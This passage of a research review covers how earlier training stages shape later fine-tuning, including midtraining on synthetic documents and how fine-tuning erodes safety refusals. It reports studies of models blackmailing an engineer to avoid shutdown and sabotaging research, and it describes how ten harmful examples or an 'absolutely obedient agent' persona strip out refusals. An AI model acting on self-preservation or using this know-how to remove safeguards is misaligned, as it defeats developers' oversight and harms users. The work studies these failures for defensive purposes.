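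Learning aptitude measures how trainable a model is, though, so it wouldn't have revealed the differences in these three experiments. Lu and colleagues' copies, for example, learned the RL tasks equally well. To catch such a difference, a developer has to run a trial of the next stage and then test the abilities that stage wasn't meant to change.

### Whether these experiments show basins or generalization

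None of the three experiments measured a loss barrier between models. Lu et al. and Sheikh measured how far the weights moved, which is a poor guide to barriers in language models, as noted earlier. The models could therefore be in different basins or at different points in the same one.

Sheikh's adapter result is evidence against a basin being the main cause of the drilled model's loss. Merging an adapter doesn't change the function the model computes, so the merged and unmerged drilled models started the instruction stage at the same point in weight space, apart from small rounding differences, and in the same basin. Yet one ended at 96.2% and the other at 86.0%. Sheikh ran the two stages in different software, but the drilled model still lost 6.7 points when Sheikh continued the old adapter in the new software. Most of the difference must therefore have come from how the updates moved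 the weights.

All three experiments mainly show changes in retention. Feng and colleagues tested whether a model still predicted the kind of text it had learned in the previous stage. Sheikh tested reasoning that the model had before the later stage, and Lu and colleagues tested refusals that SFT had taught. Lu and colleagues also looked for wider changes in the models' values, personality and tendency to agree with users, but found none that remained when they changed the scoring method.

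Sheikh's stress test on bare answers comes closest to showing a change in generalization. Every model learned from the puzzles to answer without reasoning. Afterward, the drilled model's average response on mathematics shrank from 3,058 tokens to 867, even when the test started the reasoning for it, while the once-trained model's barely changed, from 3,370 to 3,162. The drilled model seems to have applied what it learned from the puzzles to mathematics, which they didn't cover. But its responses could also be short because its reasoning was damaged, since it often stopped after a few lines or repeated itself.

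A clearer test would use a later stage that teaches a new behavior in a narrow setting, such as always asking a clarifying question before giving medical advice. Researchers could then compare how often matched copies do the same before giving advice about law or cooking. Neither copy would have learned the behavior earlier, so a difference couldn't come from one copy retaining it better.

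## Training on documents to steer what later fine-tuning teaches

Several research groups train models on documents about how an AI behaves and why, hoping to change what the models learn from later fine-tuning. The researchers then teach the models something new and check whether those trained on different documents learn different things from the same examples. This is the most direct test so far of whether one stage can shape how a model generalizes from the next.

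Other language models write the documents, which look like ordinary manuals, news articles, research papers and stories. The model usually trains on them during midtraining. Researchers call this synthetic document fine-tuning, or alignment midtraining when the documents describe how developers want an AI to behave.

The documents are supposed to help when fine-tuning examples fit more than one motive. Suppose a developer trains an assistant on examples in which it declines to falsify accounts. The model could learn to avoid dishonesty, or only to avoid breaking the law. Both motives fit the examples, just as many sets of weights fit the same data in the linear case. But they lead to different behavior when a dishonest act is legal. Documents that describe the assistant as honest, and explain why, might make the model more likely to learn honesty.

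In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) give a related reason for training on documents. They suggest that when safety training covers too few situations, a model falls back on the expectations about AIs it learned in pretraining, including from science fiction. In one of their tests, Claude Sonnet 4 sabotaged research more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. They also found that a model learned the content of Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave, better from documents than from the same content in question-and-answer form. They think this is because models learn most of their facts from documents, while chat training mainly teaches them how to use those facts.

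### Ship dispatchers with two possible motives

*Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) uses an invented world in which an AI clerk assigns crews to trading voyages. The clerk can have either of two motives. With the Coin motive, it picks the crew with the lowest total price, which maximizes profit because the payment for each voyage is fixed. With the Charter motive, it applies seven rules that don't involve price. Under three of these rules, a crew qualifies only if it has enough skill, fewer than three voyages that week, and any specialty the voyage requires. The clerk uses the other four to rank the qualified crews, starting with how few voyages each has had that year.

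In one fine-tuning example, only a crew called Kest has enough skill for the voyage. Kest is also the cheapest at 405 coins, while the next cheapest crew asks 510. A model would choose Kest under either motive, the Charter or Coin, and its answer names Kest without giving a reason. If Kest asked 600 coins, a model following the Charter would still choose it, but one following Coin would choose the crew asking 510. Baines and colleagues call an example ambiguous if both motives lead to the same choice, and they tested their models on cases where the motives lead to different choices.

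They used two Gemma 3 models, with 12 and 27 billion weights, and GLM-4.5-Air, with about 110 billion. They trained one copy of each on documents about clerks who follow the Charter, another on documents about clerks who maximize profit, and a control only on ordinary text. All the copies then went through the same general instruction tuning, on 100 million tokens, and the same fine-tuning, on 8,192 ambiguous examples. In a second version of the last stage, they replaced 164 of these examples, or 2%, with cases where the motives conflict and the answer is the cheapest crew. The table shows how often, in percent, each copy chose the Charter crew in the test. The copies trained on documents saw 50 million tokens of them (Gemma 12B) or 190 million (the other two), counting repeats.

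| Model | Charter documents | Control | Coin documents | Charter documents, 164 conflicting examples | Control, 164 conflicting examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 65 | 22 | 12 | 9 | 8 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 75 | 43 | 12 | 5 | 10 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 90 | 37 | 5 | 13 | 5 |

When fine-tuned only on ambiguous examples, GLM followed the motive in its documents. The Charter copy chose the Charter crew 90% of the time, and the Coin copy chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time. The effect was smaller in the Gemma models and absent in one with 4 billion weights.

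Before the task stage, the Charter copies favored the Charter crew about as often as their controls did. Many answers at that point named another crew or were unusable, but among those that chose either the Charter crew or the cheapest one, GLM's Charter copy and its control each chose the Charter crew about 70% of the time. In both Gemma models, the Charter copy and the control were within about two points of each other. After training on identical ambiguous examples, the two GLM copies were 53 points apart. The Charter copies therefore did not simply keep a preference they already showed before the task stage.

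This is good evidence that training on the documents changed what a later stage taught, even with instruction tuning in between. The control and Charter copies weren't perfectly matched, though. Before the task stage, GLM's control gave unusable answers 57% of the time, compared with 26% for the Charter copy, and only the Charter copy had been trained on the rules.

### Why 164 examples were enough

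The conflicting examples removed almost all of the Charter documents' effect. The score of GLM's Charter copy fell from 90% to 13%, only 8 points above a control trained on the same examples, and neither Gemma model stayed clearly above its control. Baines and colleagues ran most conditions only once, so differences of a few points mean little, but the large drop occurred at all three model sizes.

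A calculation shows why so few examples could have such a large effect. Suppose a learner begins with odds of 9 to 1 that clerks follow the Charter, and assumes that when the motives conflict, a clerk obeys its own motive nine times out of ten. An ambiguous example is equally likely under either motive, so 8,028 of them leave the odds unchanged. But a clerk with the Coin motive is nine times as likely as one with the Charter motive to pass over the Charter crew for the cheapest one. One such example makes the odds even, and a second makes them 9 to 1 in favor of Coin. Neural networks don't follow this rule exactly, but the 164 examples were the only ones that distinguished the two motives, and all of them favored Coin.

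A developer who demonstrates profit-seeking 164 times may want the model to learn it, so the collapse isn't clearly a flaw in midtraining. But the collapse is a problem when the conflicting examples are mistakes, because a developer can't expect to find every mistake in a large dataset. The researchers also tried a mixture in which 10% of the examples favored the Charter, 10% favored Coin and the rest were ambiguous. Even this balanced evidence removed most of the documents' effect.

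Baines and colleagues increased the Charter documents about fivefold, to a billion tokens, but GLM's Charter choices after the conflicting examples rose only from 13% to 17%. They describe the reversal as working in both directions, but GLM's Coin copy was more resistant. After 164 examples that favored the Charter, it still chose the cheapest crew 46% of the time and the Charter crew 38%, while the control chose the Charter crew 77% of the time. The Gemma models showed little or no such resistance.

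The conflicting examples also made GLM sensitive to price. After ambiguous fine-tuning, the Charter copy kept choosing the Charter crew even as its price rose relative to the cheapest crew's. After the conflicting examples, it chose the Charter crew much less often as the price gap grew.

Despite this, the model still recited the Charter. The versions trained with and without conflicting examples did about equally well on a quiz about the rules, listed the rules about equally often when asked how they would pick a crew, and were about equally likely to put rules before profit in questions about other situations. A developer who only talked to the model would not have noticed the change.

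Nothing in these results suggests that the documents moved the model into a basin that fine-tuning could not leave. The task stage trained only a LoRA adapter, for 512 updates, and 2% of its examples largely determined the result. Baines and colleagues did not measure barriers, but if a barrier had confined the model to the Charter motive, the model should have been harder to change.

### Rules that fine-tuning left out

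Documents might also teach rules that the fine-tuning examples never demonstrate. To test this, Baines and colleagues used documents that covered all seven of the Charter's rules. The fine-tuning examples all followed the Charter, but only five of the rules ever decided the answer. The other two were the weekly limit on voyages and a tie-break that favors crews with more deferrals that quarter.

Both the Charter copies and the controls learned the five demonstrated rules almost perfectly, so the documents were unnecessary for those. For the two rules that were not demonstrated, the documents raised correct choices from 19% to 53% in GLM and from 26% to 37% in the larger Gemma model. That is a real gain, at least in GLM, but even GLM still chose wrongly about half the time, so it had not reliably learned those two rules.

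Much of the benefit came from worked examples, which appeared in about half the documents and applied the rules to a specific case to reach a decision. When the researchers replaced the worked examples of the two missing rules with general descriptions, the gains shrank. In a separate test with the smaller Gemma model, they removed every worked example and used ambiguous fine-tuning again. The model chose the Charter crew 37% of the time, compared with 65% for the full set of documents and 22% for the control. This matters because developers hope to use documents for situations they can't demonstrate.

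Baines and colleagues found a similar weakness with an invented programming language, Python 4. The documents described eight unusual features, and later fine-tuning demonstrated four of them. Before fine-tuning, GLM used the other four features in 75% of the problems designed to require them. After fine-tuning on 1,024 examples, it used them in 50%, and the smallest model fell from 48% to 9%. The controls almost never used them, so the documents still had an effect, but fine-tuning weakened it. This may be because the demonstrated programs were complete without these features, so imitating the programs made the features less likely. This would resemble the suppression that Luo and colleagues saw when they fine-tuned a model on only half of its grammar rules.

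### The same task under reinforcement learning

The documents had less effect when RL replaced SFT in the task stage. For this test, Baines and colleagues needed a model that could already reason, so they trained a base model on the documents and added the resulting task vector to Gemma 4 26B, a released assistant.

After SFT on ambiguous examples, the Charter documents raised Charter choices by at least 20 points. After RL on the same cases without reasoning, the increase was only 8 points, and both copies mostly chose the cheapest crew. With reasoning, the Charter copy began with a moderate lead, which shrank slightly during RL. In its reasoning, this copy sometimes quoted Charter phrases that had appeared only in the documents and used the rules to narrow the choice, but then picked the cheapest crew.

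RL reinforces answers the model already gives. Before the task stage, this Charter copy chose the cheapest crew slightly more often than the Charter crew, so rewarding it when the two were the same crew may have strengthened the more common habit. But the same copy also chose the cheapest crew more often than the Charter crew after SFT, so this early preference can't fully explain the difference between the methods.

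### Separating two effects of the documents

Documents can make a model favor something directly, without changing what it learns from later fine-tuning. To separate the two effects, Baines and colleagues compare four versions of a model, much as the additivity test for task vectors does:

(documents and fine-tuning) − (fine-tuning only) − (documents only) + (neither)

Each term is a score for the trait of interest. If the effects of the documents and the fine-tuning are additive, the result is zero. A positive result means the documents increased the effect of the fine-tuning.

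They applied this test to Model Spec Midtraining, a method that Li and colleagues published earlier in 2026. In one of its experiments, the documents link a liking for cream cheese to either affordability or America, and fine-tuning then teaches the model to favor cream cheese. The experiment measures whether the model comes to favor affordable or American things in general. Across six models and both traits, six of the twelve results were clearly positive, one was marginally positive, and five could not be distinguished from zero. The model with the largest effect for affordability showed none for America. The evidence is much less consistent than in the dispatch task, although these models were smaller than GLM and each result came from one training run.

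O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, used documents for nearly the opposite purpose, to stop a model from generalizing a bad lesson. They added a new token to the model's vocabulary to name a special mode. Their documents described AIs that give harmful advice or otherwise behave badly in that mode, but behave well outside it. After general instruction tuning, they fine-tuned the model on about 18,000 conversations containing risky medical, financial and sports advice, with a system prompt saying it was in that mode. They then tested the model without the prompt.

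For a base model with 120 billion weights, the documents reduced the rate of risky advice outside the special mode from 49% to 21%, and the average rate on six broader tests of misalignment from 41% to 17%. The comparison model received the same prompts and fine-tuning but no documents. Before the risky-advice stage, the model trained on the documents misbehaved in at most about 2% of its answers. The documents therefore changed how far a newly taught behavior spread, which earlier experiments on refusal and reasoning could not show. The model could still generalize other behaviors from that stage. For instance, when the harmful answers were also in German, it still used German when answering other questions.

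However, risky advice also rose, from 21% to 51%, when the system prompt said "quarantine mode" in ordinary words without the new token. The same prompt had no effect before the risky-advice stage, so fine-tuning must have linked the behavior to related words as well as to the token.

The method did not work consistently in a 30-billion-parameter model and gave mixed results in a 550-billion-parameter one. In the 120-billion-parameter model, 300 million tokens of documents worked better than 1.8 billion. A simpler method, inoculation prompting, adds an open request for harmful advice to the system prompt during fine-tuning. It reduced risky advice further than the documents did and performed about as well on the broader tests. The documents did better in one RL experiment that rewarded only harmful advice. The model trained on the broadest set of documents stayed near zero outside the special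 mode in every run, while inoculation prompting failed in at least one.

### Whether the effect lasts through ordinary post-training

The experiments so far used later stages designed to interact with the documents. The evidence conflicts on whether documents still help after the training that models normally receive.

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. For one model, about 1% of the training text was documents about AIs that behave well in high-stakes situations. They tested each model on questions that offer an aligned and a misaligned action in a given situation, such as accepting or avoiding a shutdown. The documents reduced misaligned choices from 45% to 9% on questions about scenarios they covered, and from 40% to 6% on other questions. After both models had the same SFT and DPO, and with a prompt to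 be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on the documents still chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained without them.

The timing of the good-AI documents made little difference after post-training. Models that saw them throughout pretraining and midtraining chose the misaligned action 13.2% of the time, and models that saw far fewer of them, only in the last 1% of training, chose it 15.2% of the time. But the documents did not prevent emergent misalignment when Tice and colleagues fine-tuned models on narrowly harmful data. So the documents can improve a model's choices without changing how it generalizes from a harmful later stage.

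OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) tested the same kind of documents on a model about the size of the company's o4-mini reasoning model. One copy trained on 340 million tokens about well-behaved AIs, another on the same amount of text about badly behaved ones, and a third on neither. All three then went through SFT and RL on mathematics, coding and reasoning questions, without safety training.

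On Tice and colleagues' questions, the copies still ranked in the expected order, but the differences were smaller. On most chat tests, the copy trained on good examples and the copy trained on bad ones scored about the same, and both did at least as well as the copy without documents. On tests in which the model acts as an agent, such as writing code for impossible tasks or working under rules it could secretly break, the three copies' average scores did not differ significantly.

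Kutasov and colleagues report more lasting effects. They trained a model on documents about Claude's constitution and stories about AIs that behave admirably, then on a small amount of general chat data. In their main test, the model works in a fictional company and can blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. The documents and stories reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. In a separate experiment with smaller models, copies trained on constitution documents began RL with better scores than a baseline and kept their lead throughout.

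Two smaller studies give mixed results. According to Baines and colleagues, Cho and colleagues' *Constitutional Midtraining* (2026) finds benefits in several settings, but they are weaker when a model has to resist active pressure or conflict after SFT. In *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026), Brazilek and Tidmarsh trained an 8-billion-parameter model on about 3,000 documents that encouraged compassion toward animals. It scored 77% on questions about animal welfare, compared with 40% for a model trained on a similar number of chat examples. After both models were trained on 2,500 unrelated instruction examples, they scored 48% and 42%, and after 5,000 they both scored about 52%.

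### What could explain the disagreement

The studies differ in their models, documents, later training and tests, so comparing their results doesn't isolate the effect of any one of these. The table lists the main results.

| Study | Later training | Test | Effect of the documents afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tice and colleagues | SFT and DPO, with some safety data | Questions close to the documents | Large |
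| OpenAI | Reasoning SFT and RL, no safety data | The same kind of questions | Smaller, but clear |
| OpenAI | Reasoning SFT and RL, no safety data | Chat and agent tasks | Mostly gone |
| Kutasov and colleagues | RL that rewarded harmlessness | Blackmail and similar agent tasks | Lead remained |
| Brazilek and Tidmarsh | Unrelated instruction examples | Animal welfare questions | Gone after 5,000 examples |
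| Baines and colleagues | Ambiguous examples | Cases where the motives conflict | Large |
| Baines and colleagues | 2% conflicting examples | Cases where the motives conflict | Mostly gone |

Tice and colleagues and OpenAI probably got different results largely because their tests differed in how closely they resembled the training documents. Both used the same kind of documents, and both found an effect on questions about similar scenarios. OpenAI's effect mostly disappeared on tests that looked very different from the documents, and Tice and colleagues' models were too small for such tests. But this explanation doesn't account for Kutasov and colleagues' result, because acting as an agent in a fictional company is also very different from reading about a constitution.

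Whether later training supports the documents also seems to matter. Kutasov and colleagues ran RL on tasks that targeted harmlessness, which rewarded much the same behavior that the documents described. Their results show that the two kinds of training work well together, but they don't show that the lead would survive RL on mathematics and coding alone. They also don't expect documents to stop a model from learning to cheat in tasks that reward cheating.

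Another test of Li and colleagues' method by Baines and colleagues supports this explanation. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on answers that agreed with its documents, then replaced 2% of the answers with ones that opposed the documents. Misalignment in agent tasks rose from 6% to 31%, compared with 65% for a model that received the same mixture without the documents. With 20% opposing answers, misalignment reached 67%, about the level of the original model. The documents therefore still halved misalignment at 2%, whereas in the dispatch task the Charter copies kept almost no lead with 2% conflicting examples. This may be because the other 98% of the examples supported the documents in the Qwen test but were neutral in the dispatch task.

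Later training that is unrelated to the documents has had different effects in different studies. In the linear model, such training would not change the documents' influence. This roughly fits Tice and colleagues' result, because their safety data were mostly about misuse by people rather than AIs seeking power or avoiding shutdown. It doesn't fit the rapid loss of the animal-welfare lead. Brazilek and Tidmarsh, who trained on documents after the model had become an assistant, suggest that order matters. They also used far fewer documents and trained only a LoRA adapter. The later training method may matter too, since in a related experiment they found that SFT greatly reduced the compassion score while RL did not. That agrees with Liu and colleagues' finding that SFT overwrites earlier answers more readily than RL does.

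The documents' content could also explain some of the difference. Tice and colleagues' documents mostly describe AIs choosing between two actions in particular scenarios. Anthropic's documents describe the character of the assistant the model will become, and its stories include an AI's reasons for its decisions. Brazilek and Tidmarsh found that their documents worked better when they linked compassion to AI assistants specifically. In chat training, Kutasov and colleagues found that examples of an AI declining to misbehave reduced misalignment only from 22% to 15%, but examples in which it also discussed its ethical reasons reduced it to 3%. This is compatible with the importance of worked examples in the dispatch task, because a worked example can show both an action and the reason for it.

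Some of the benefit may depend little on which behavior the documents recommend. After post-training, Tice and colleagues' model trained on stories of badly behaved AIs chose fewer misaligned actions than the ordinary model. OpenAI's corresponding model also matched or beat its baseline on the chat tests. In O'Brien and colleagues' experiment, documents about a harmless special mode, such as one where the AI relates everything to baking, gave roughly two thirds of the improvement on the broader tests, but less than a third of the improvement on risky advice. Any text about AI behavior may make the subject more familiar to the model, and so make good behavior easier to teach later. Familiarity can't explain the ambiguous dispatch results, where Charter and Coin documents pushed the same model in opposite directions.

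Researchers could separate these explanations by training copies of one model on two opposing sets of documents, then putting the copies through later fine-tuning stages that support, contradict or are unrelated to each set. They would test every copy before and after each stage, in situations both similar to and far from those in the documents. Baines and colleagues have done part of this for a simple invented task, but not for the agent tasks that OpenAI and Anthropic disagree about.

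## What further fine-tuning does to safety training

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Qi, Zeng and colleagues tested how well refusals in Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo survive further fine-tuning. They gave each model 330 harmful requests before and after fine-tuning, and GPT-4 scored every answer for harmfulness from 1 to 5. The table shows the percentage of answers that scored 5.

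| Later training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama-2-7B-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples | 1.8 → 88.8 | 0.3 → 50.0 |
| 100 harmful examples | 1.8 → 91.8 | 0.3 → 80.0 |
| 10 examples of an obedient persona | 0 → 87.3 | 0 → 72.1 |
| Alpaca (general instructions) | 5.5 → 31.8 | 0.3 → 16.1 |
| Dolly (general instructions) | 4.5 → 23.9 | 0.6 → 12.1 |

Training on ten harmful examples cost less than $0.20 through OpenAI's service and took five updates in Llama. The persona examples described the model as an "absolutely obedient agent" and showed it affirming this before carrying out harmless requests.

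Part of the gap between harmful and harmless data may come from training settings. For Llama, the harmful runs used a learning rate of 0.00005 and batches of 10 examples, while the harmless runs used 0.00002 and batches of 128. When Qi and colleagues trained on Alpaca with the higher rate and smaller batches, the damage generally increased.

Later work shows that harmless data can do much less or much more damage than this. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat and Google's Gemma-1.1-7B-IT on the same harmless datasets. Training on conversation summaries raised the rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 23.4% in Llama, but only from 1.8% to 2.0% in Gemma. Training on grade-school mathematics did little damage to either model's safety. But training on 100 harmful examples raised the rate above 80% in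 both.

At the other extreme, *When Safety Routing Breaks* reports that five passes through just 100 Alpaca examples raised harmful answers from 6.2% to 75.4% in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. This run updated all the weights and damaged more than safety, since the model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, also fell from 68.6% to 55.0%. A longer run with a LoRA adapter gives clearer evidence that safety can be especially fragile. After 5,000 examples, harmful answers had risen to 44.8%, while MMLU had fallen only to 65.3%. The same training raised harmful answers only from 7.3% to 9.1% in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

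### Refusals that depend on the first few words

One proposed cause is that safety training mostly changes how a reply begins. Llama-2-7B-Chat opens 96.1% of its replies to harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The base model, which has no safety training, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of these requests. When Qi and colleagues began its replies with a refusal phrase, the rate fell to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the phrase. A model can therefore appear safe even if training changes little more than its opening words.

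The probability of a harmful reply is the probability that the model opens harmfully times the probability that it then continues harmfully. Suppose safety training lowers the opening probability from 0.9 to 0.01 but leaves the continuation probability at 0.9. The model then gives a harmful reply 0.9% of the time. If later fine-tuning returns the opening probability to 0.9, the rate rises to 81%. If safety training had also lowered the continuation probability to 0.1, the same change would raise the rate to only 9%.

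The continuation does seem poorly protected in Llama-2-7B-Chat. When Qi and colleagues supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, the model completed it harmfully 42.1% of the time. They suggest this is because training examples rarely show a refusal after a harmful opening. RL doesn't correct this either, since a model that always opens with a refusal almost never produces a harmful continuation for training to penalize.

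Fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples changed the first few tokens of the model's answers most, and harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 87.9% in six updates. A test with harmless conversation summaries gives better evidence that changes to the opening tokens cause accidental damage to safety training. Harmful answers rose to 23.4% after ordinary fine-tuning on the summaries, but only to 3.2% when the researchers penalized changes to the first five tokens. The model trained with the penalty still learned to summarize almost as well.

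Safety training can also affect more than the first few tokens of a response. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that staged preference training suppressed unsafe text at tokens 20 to 100 2.7 times as strongly as standard DPO. Qi and colleagues trained Llama to return to a refusal after a harmful opening, which reduced how much safety it lost in later fine-tuning on harmless data. Fine-tuning on harmful data could still break its safety, so the problem can't only be that safety training is limited to the first few tokens.

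### Drift back toward pretraining

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, propose that models tend to return to what they learned in pretraining, which they call elasticity. They treat a language model as a program that compresses several datasets with limited capacity. In their theory, fine-tuning on a small new dataset worsens the compression of each older dataset in inverse proportion to that dataset's size. If the pretraining data are a thousand times larger than the safety data, the model's fit to the safety data worsens a thousand times as much as its fit to the pretraining data. Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the weaker one stretches more.

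The theorem assumes that the model trains on all the datasets together rather than in stages. In the linear model, the number of examples in an earlier stage has no direct effect on what survives a later one. The theorem therefore suggests a possible mechanism for elasticity, but the evidence for it in real models comes from experiments.

In the first experiment, Ji and colleagues saved three checkpoints during supervised fine-tuning and trained each one on answers written by the others. Training a later checkpoint on an earlier one's answers always gave a lower loss than training the earlier one on the later one's answers. For one pair of neighboring Llama2-7B checkpoints on Alpaca, the loss was 0.159 in the backward direction and 0.202 in the forward direction, but some other gaps were tiny. Loss also depends on how predictable the target text is, so the backward losses may be lower only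 because earlier checkpoints write more predictable answers.

Ji and colleagues' second experiment tests more directly whether safety lasts. They trained models on 1,000 to 10,000 safe examples, then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. Models trained on more safe examples started out safer but lost safety faster and ended up less safe. Across Qwen models of 0.5 to 7 billion weights, the initial decline was steeper in larger models. It was also steeper in TinyLlama checkpoints with more pretraining. This resembles Springer and colleagues' finding that longer pretraining can make a model more fragile.

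But unsafe examples teach unsafe answers directly, so this experiment can't separate a pull toward pretraining from ordinary learning. *When Safety Routing Breaks* provides a cleaner test by using harmless data, and its results go against the theory's prediction. Chat models first received extra safety training on either 256 or 10,000 examples, after which every model had a harmful-answer rate of 0%. After fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples, Llama's rate was 85.7% with 256 safety examples and 59.6% with 10,000. Qwen's rates were 72.4% and 67.5%. More safety training also gave more protection after 5,000 Alpaca examples and after 100 from Dolly. The faster loss that Ji and colleagues saw may therefore be specific to data that oppose the safety training.

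*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) connects elasticity to individual training examples, attributing the drift to those with large gradients, where the safe model's predictions differ most from the targets. Choosing examples carefully helps but may not be enough. In the Llama-3.1 experiments, models fine-tuned on 100 randomly chosen Alpaca examples gave harmful answers 76.2% of the time, compared with 52.7% for the 100 examples whose gradients least resembled those of harmful data.

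### Recognizing harm without refusing

A third explanation is that the fine-tuned model still detects harmful requests, but this detection no longer leads to a refusal. *When Safety Routing Breaks* calls this a failure of output routing. The paper measured how sensitive the model's answers were to small changes in the weights. After fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, the sensitivity of refusals to changes in part of the last layer rose 11.2-fold, while that of answers to science questions rose only about 1.2-fold.

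They also converted the hidden states at each layer into scores for possible next tokens. In the fine-tuned model, the scores for refusal words still rose through the later layers, but the scores for compliant words rose earlier and went higher. The model therefore still produced a refusal signal, but a stronger signal to comply overrode it.

Copying the safe model's final hidden state into the fine-tuned model restored 96.9% of the original preference for refusing. This does little to locate the damage, because the model computes its first token almost directly from that state, so the copy would restore the refusal wherever in the network the damage had occurred. Copying states from earlier layers restored less, which is more informative because it suggests that the fine-tuned model's later layers can shift a safe state toward compliance.

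Ten safety examples brought harmful answers back to 0% after the 100-example run, and 50 were enough after the 5,000-example run. In the Llama model with the most safety training, opening the reply with "I'm sorry" reduced harmful answers from 59.6% to 2.1%. The researchers conclude that the representations behind safety are intact. That seems right for the ability to recognize harm, but the model may have learned to do so in pretraining. The Llama-2 base model also became much safer when its reply began with a refusal, though it had no safety training. The test of recovery from a few safety examples therefore needs a model without safety training as a control, as do Zheng and colleagues' restored refusals.

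The routing explanation fits well with the one about opening words. Under both, fine-tuning changes whether the model refuses or complies at the start of its reply, and leaves much of its other knowledge in place.

### Does safety occupy its own directions?

*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* argues that safety depends on a small number of directions in weight space, along which the loss is sharply curved. If other abilities didn't need those directions, a developer could prevent later updates from moving the weights along them. *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation* (2025) describes a defense of this kind and reports that it preserves safety and performance on the new task.

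Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, looked for separate safety directions in five Llama and Qwen models with about 1 to 7 billion weights. To find them, they subtracted each base model's weights from those of its aligned version and took the directions of largest change. They then fine-tuned the aligned model on mathematics or on harmful examples, and kept only the part of the update that lay in those directions. The directions contained no more of either update than random directions did. But changes of the same size had a larger effect along these directions than along random ones, both in improving mathematics and in increasing harmful answers, so the directions seem to matter for learning in general.

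Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B on a mixture of 80% mathematics and 20% harmful examples raised its mathematics accuracy from 74% to 81% and its harmfulness score from 1.30 to 1.96, on a scale from 1 to 5. As Ponkshe and colleagues removed more of the fine-tuning update, the increase in accuracy shrank along with the increase in harmfulness, so the removal did not isolate the harm.

They also found that the mathematics and harmful updates overlapped more with each other than the harmful update did with the change made by alignment training. But the first two updates came from the same checkpoint and a similar training procedure, which could explain some of the overlap.

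Safety can depend on only a few directions even if other abilities use them too. Suppose a linear model's refusals depend only on its first weight, and a mathematics example has the input (1,1) and requires the output to rise by 2. Training raises both weights by 1. Reversing the first weight's change afterwards protects refusal but loses half the mathematics gain. If the developer instead holds the first weight fixed during training, the second rises by 2, and the model learns the mathematics with refusal unchanged. Ponkshe and colleagues removed directions after training, while the guardrail method restricts updates during training, so the two results are compatible. *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization* (2026) likewise cites evidence both for identifiable safety-critical parts of a network and for heavy overlap between safety and usefulness.

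### Safety training that survived in agents

In *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, Plaut (2026) found much less loss of safety. The models acted as agents in 144 simulated tasks from the ToolEmu benchmark, and other models scored them from 0 to 3 for safety and for helpfulness. Most of the tasks are legitimate requests that a careless agent could carry out dangerously. In one, the user asks for a larger dose of a patient's diabetes drug without saying how much larger.

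Plaut had expected released models to behave safely at first and then lose that safety. But the open models were already careless, despite their developers' safety training, and usually acted at the first opportunity. Plaut therefore trained four of them for safety with DPO, then for helpfulness with a second round of DPO, using LoRA adapters both times. Persistence is

[S(safety, then helpfulness) − S(helpfulness only)] / [S(safety only) − S(helpfulness only)]

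where S is the average safety score after the training in brackets. Suppose safety training alone gives a score of 2.5, helpfulness training alone gives 1.5, and safety followed by helpfulness gives 2.3. Persistence is then 0.8, so 80% of the safety gain survived. A value of 0 would mean that helpfulness training had removed the whole gain.

Plaut tried two values of DPO's β, and average persistence was 0.84 at both. Individual results ranged from 0.64 for Mistral NeMo 12B to 1.05 for Qwen 2.5 7B (confidence interval 0.81 to 1.38).

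Safety training had the larger effect whether it came first or second, so these results don't mean that the first stage generally has more influence. When helpfulness training came first, safety training removed nearly all of its gain, leaving an average persistence of 0.11 or 0.04. In either order, the models ended up close to the safety-only model. Plaut acknowledges that the helpfulness training may simply have been ineffective.

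Much of the safety gain may also have survived because the later data did not train against it. After safety training, one model responded to the drug request by asking for the new dose instead of guessing it. Such answers typically score 3 for safety and 2 for helpfulness. Plaut used only preference pairs whose scores differed by at least 2, and the maximum score was 3, so an answer that scored 2 for helpfulness could be preferred but never rejected. Helpfulness training could teach the model not to refuse outright, since a refusal scores 0, but it gave the model little direct reason to stop asking questions.

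### Beneficial traits under pressure

In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI tested resistance to openly harmful training. They replaced 5% of a model's ordinary RL data with conversations in which it was rewarded for traits such as honesty and openness to correction. This model did better on 44 of 53 other tests of alignment and benefit than a model that had the same amount of ordinary RL.

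The researchers then applied two kinds of pressure. The first was prompting the model either to act as a bad medical adviser or to give prohibited mental-health responses. The medical prompt lowered the ordinary model's average score on five health tests from 0.395 to 0.144, and the trait-trained model's from 0.455 to 0.336. The mental-health prompt lowered the ordinary model's score to 0.184 and the trait-trained model's to 0.423. A prompt to act as a careful medical adviser helped both models about equally, so the trait-trained model had not simply become less responsive to instructions. But prompts leave the weights unchanged, so this test doesn't show how well the traits survive another training stage.

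The second kind of pressure was fine-tuning on inaccurate or unsafe medical advice. The table shows how far scores fell on a scale from 0 to 1. The comparison model had not yet gone through any RL.

| Test | Before RL | After RL with beneficial traits |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| HealthBench Professional | 0.30 | 0.21 |
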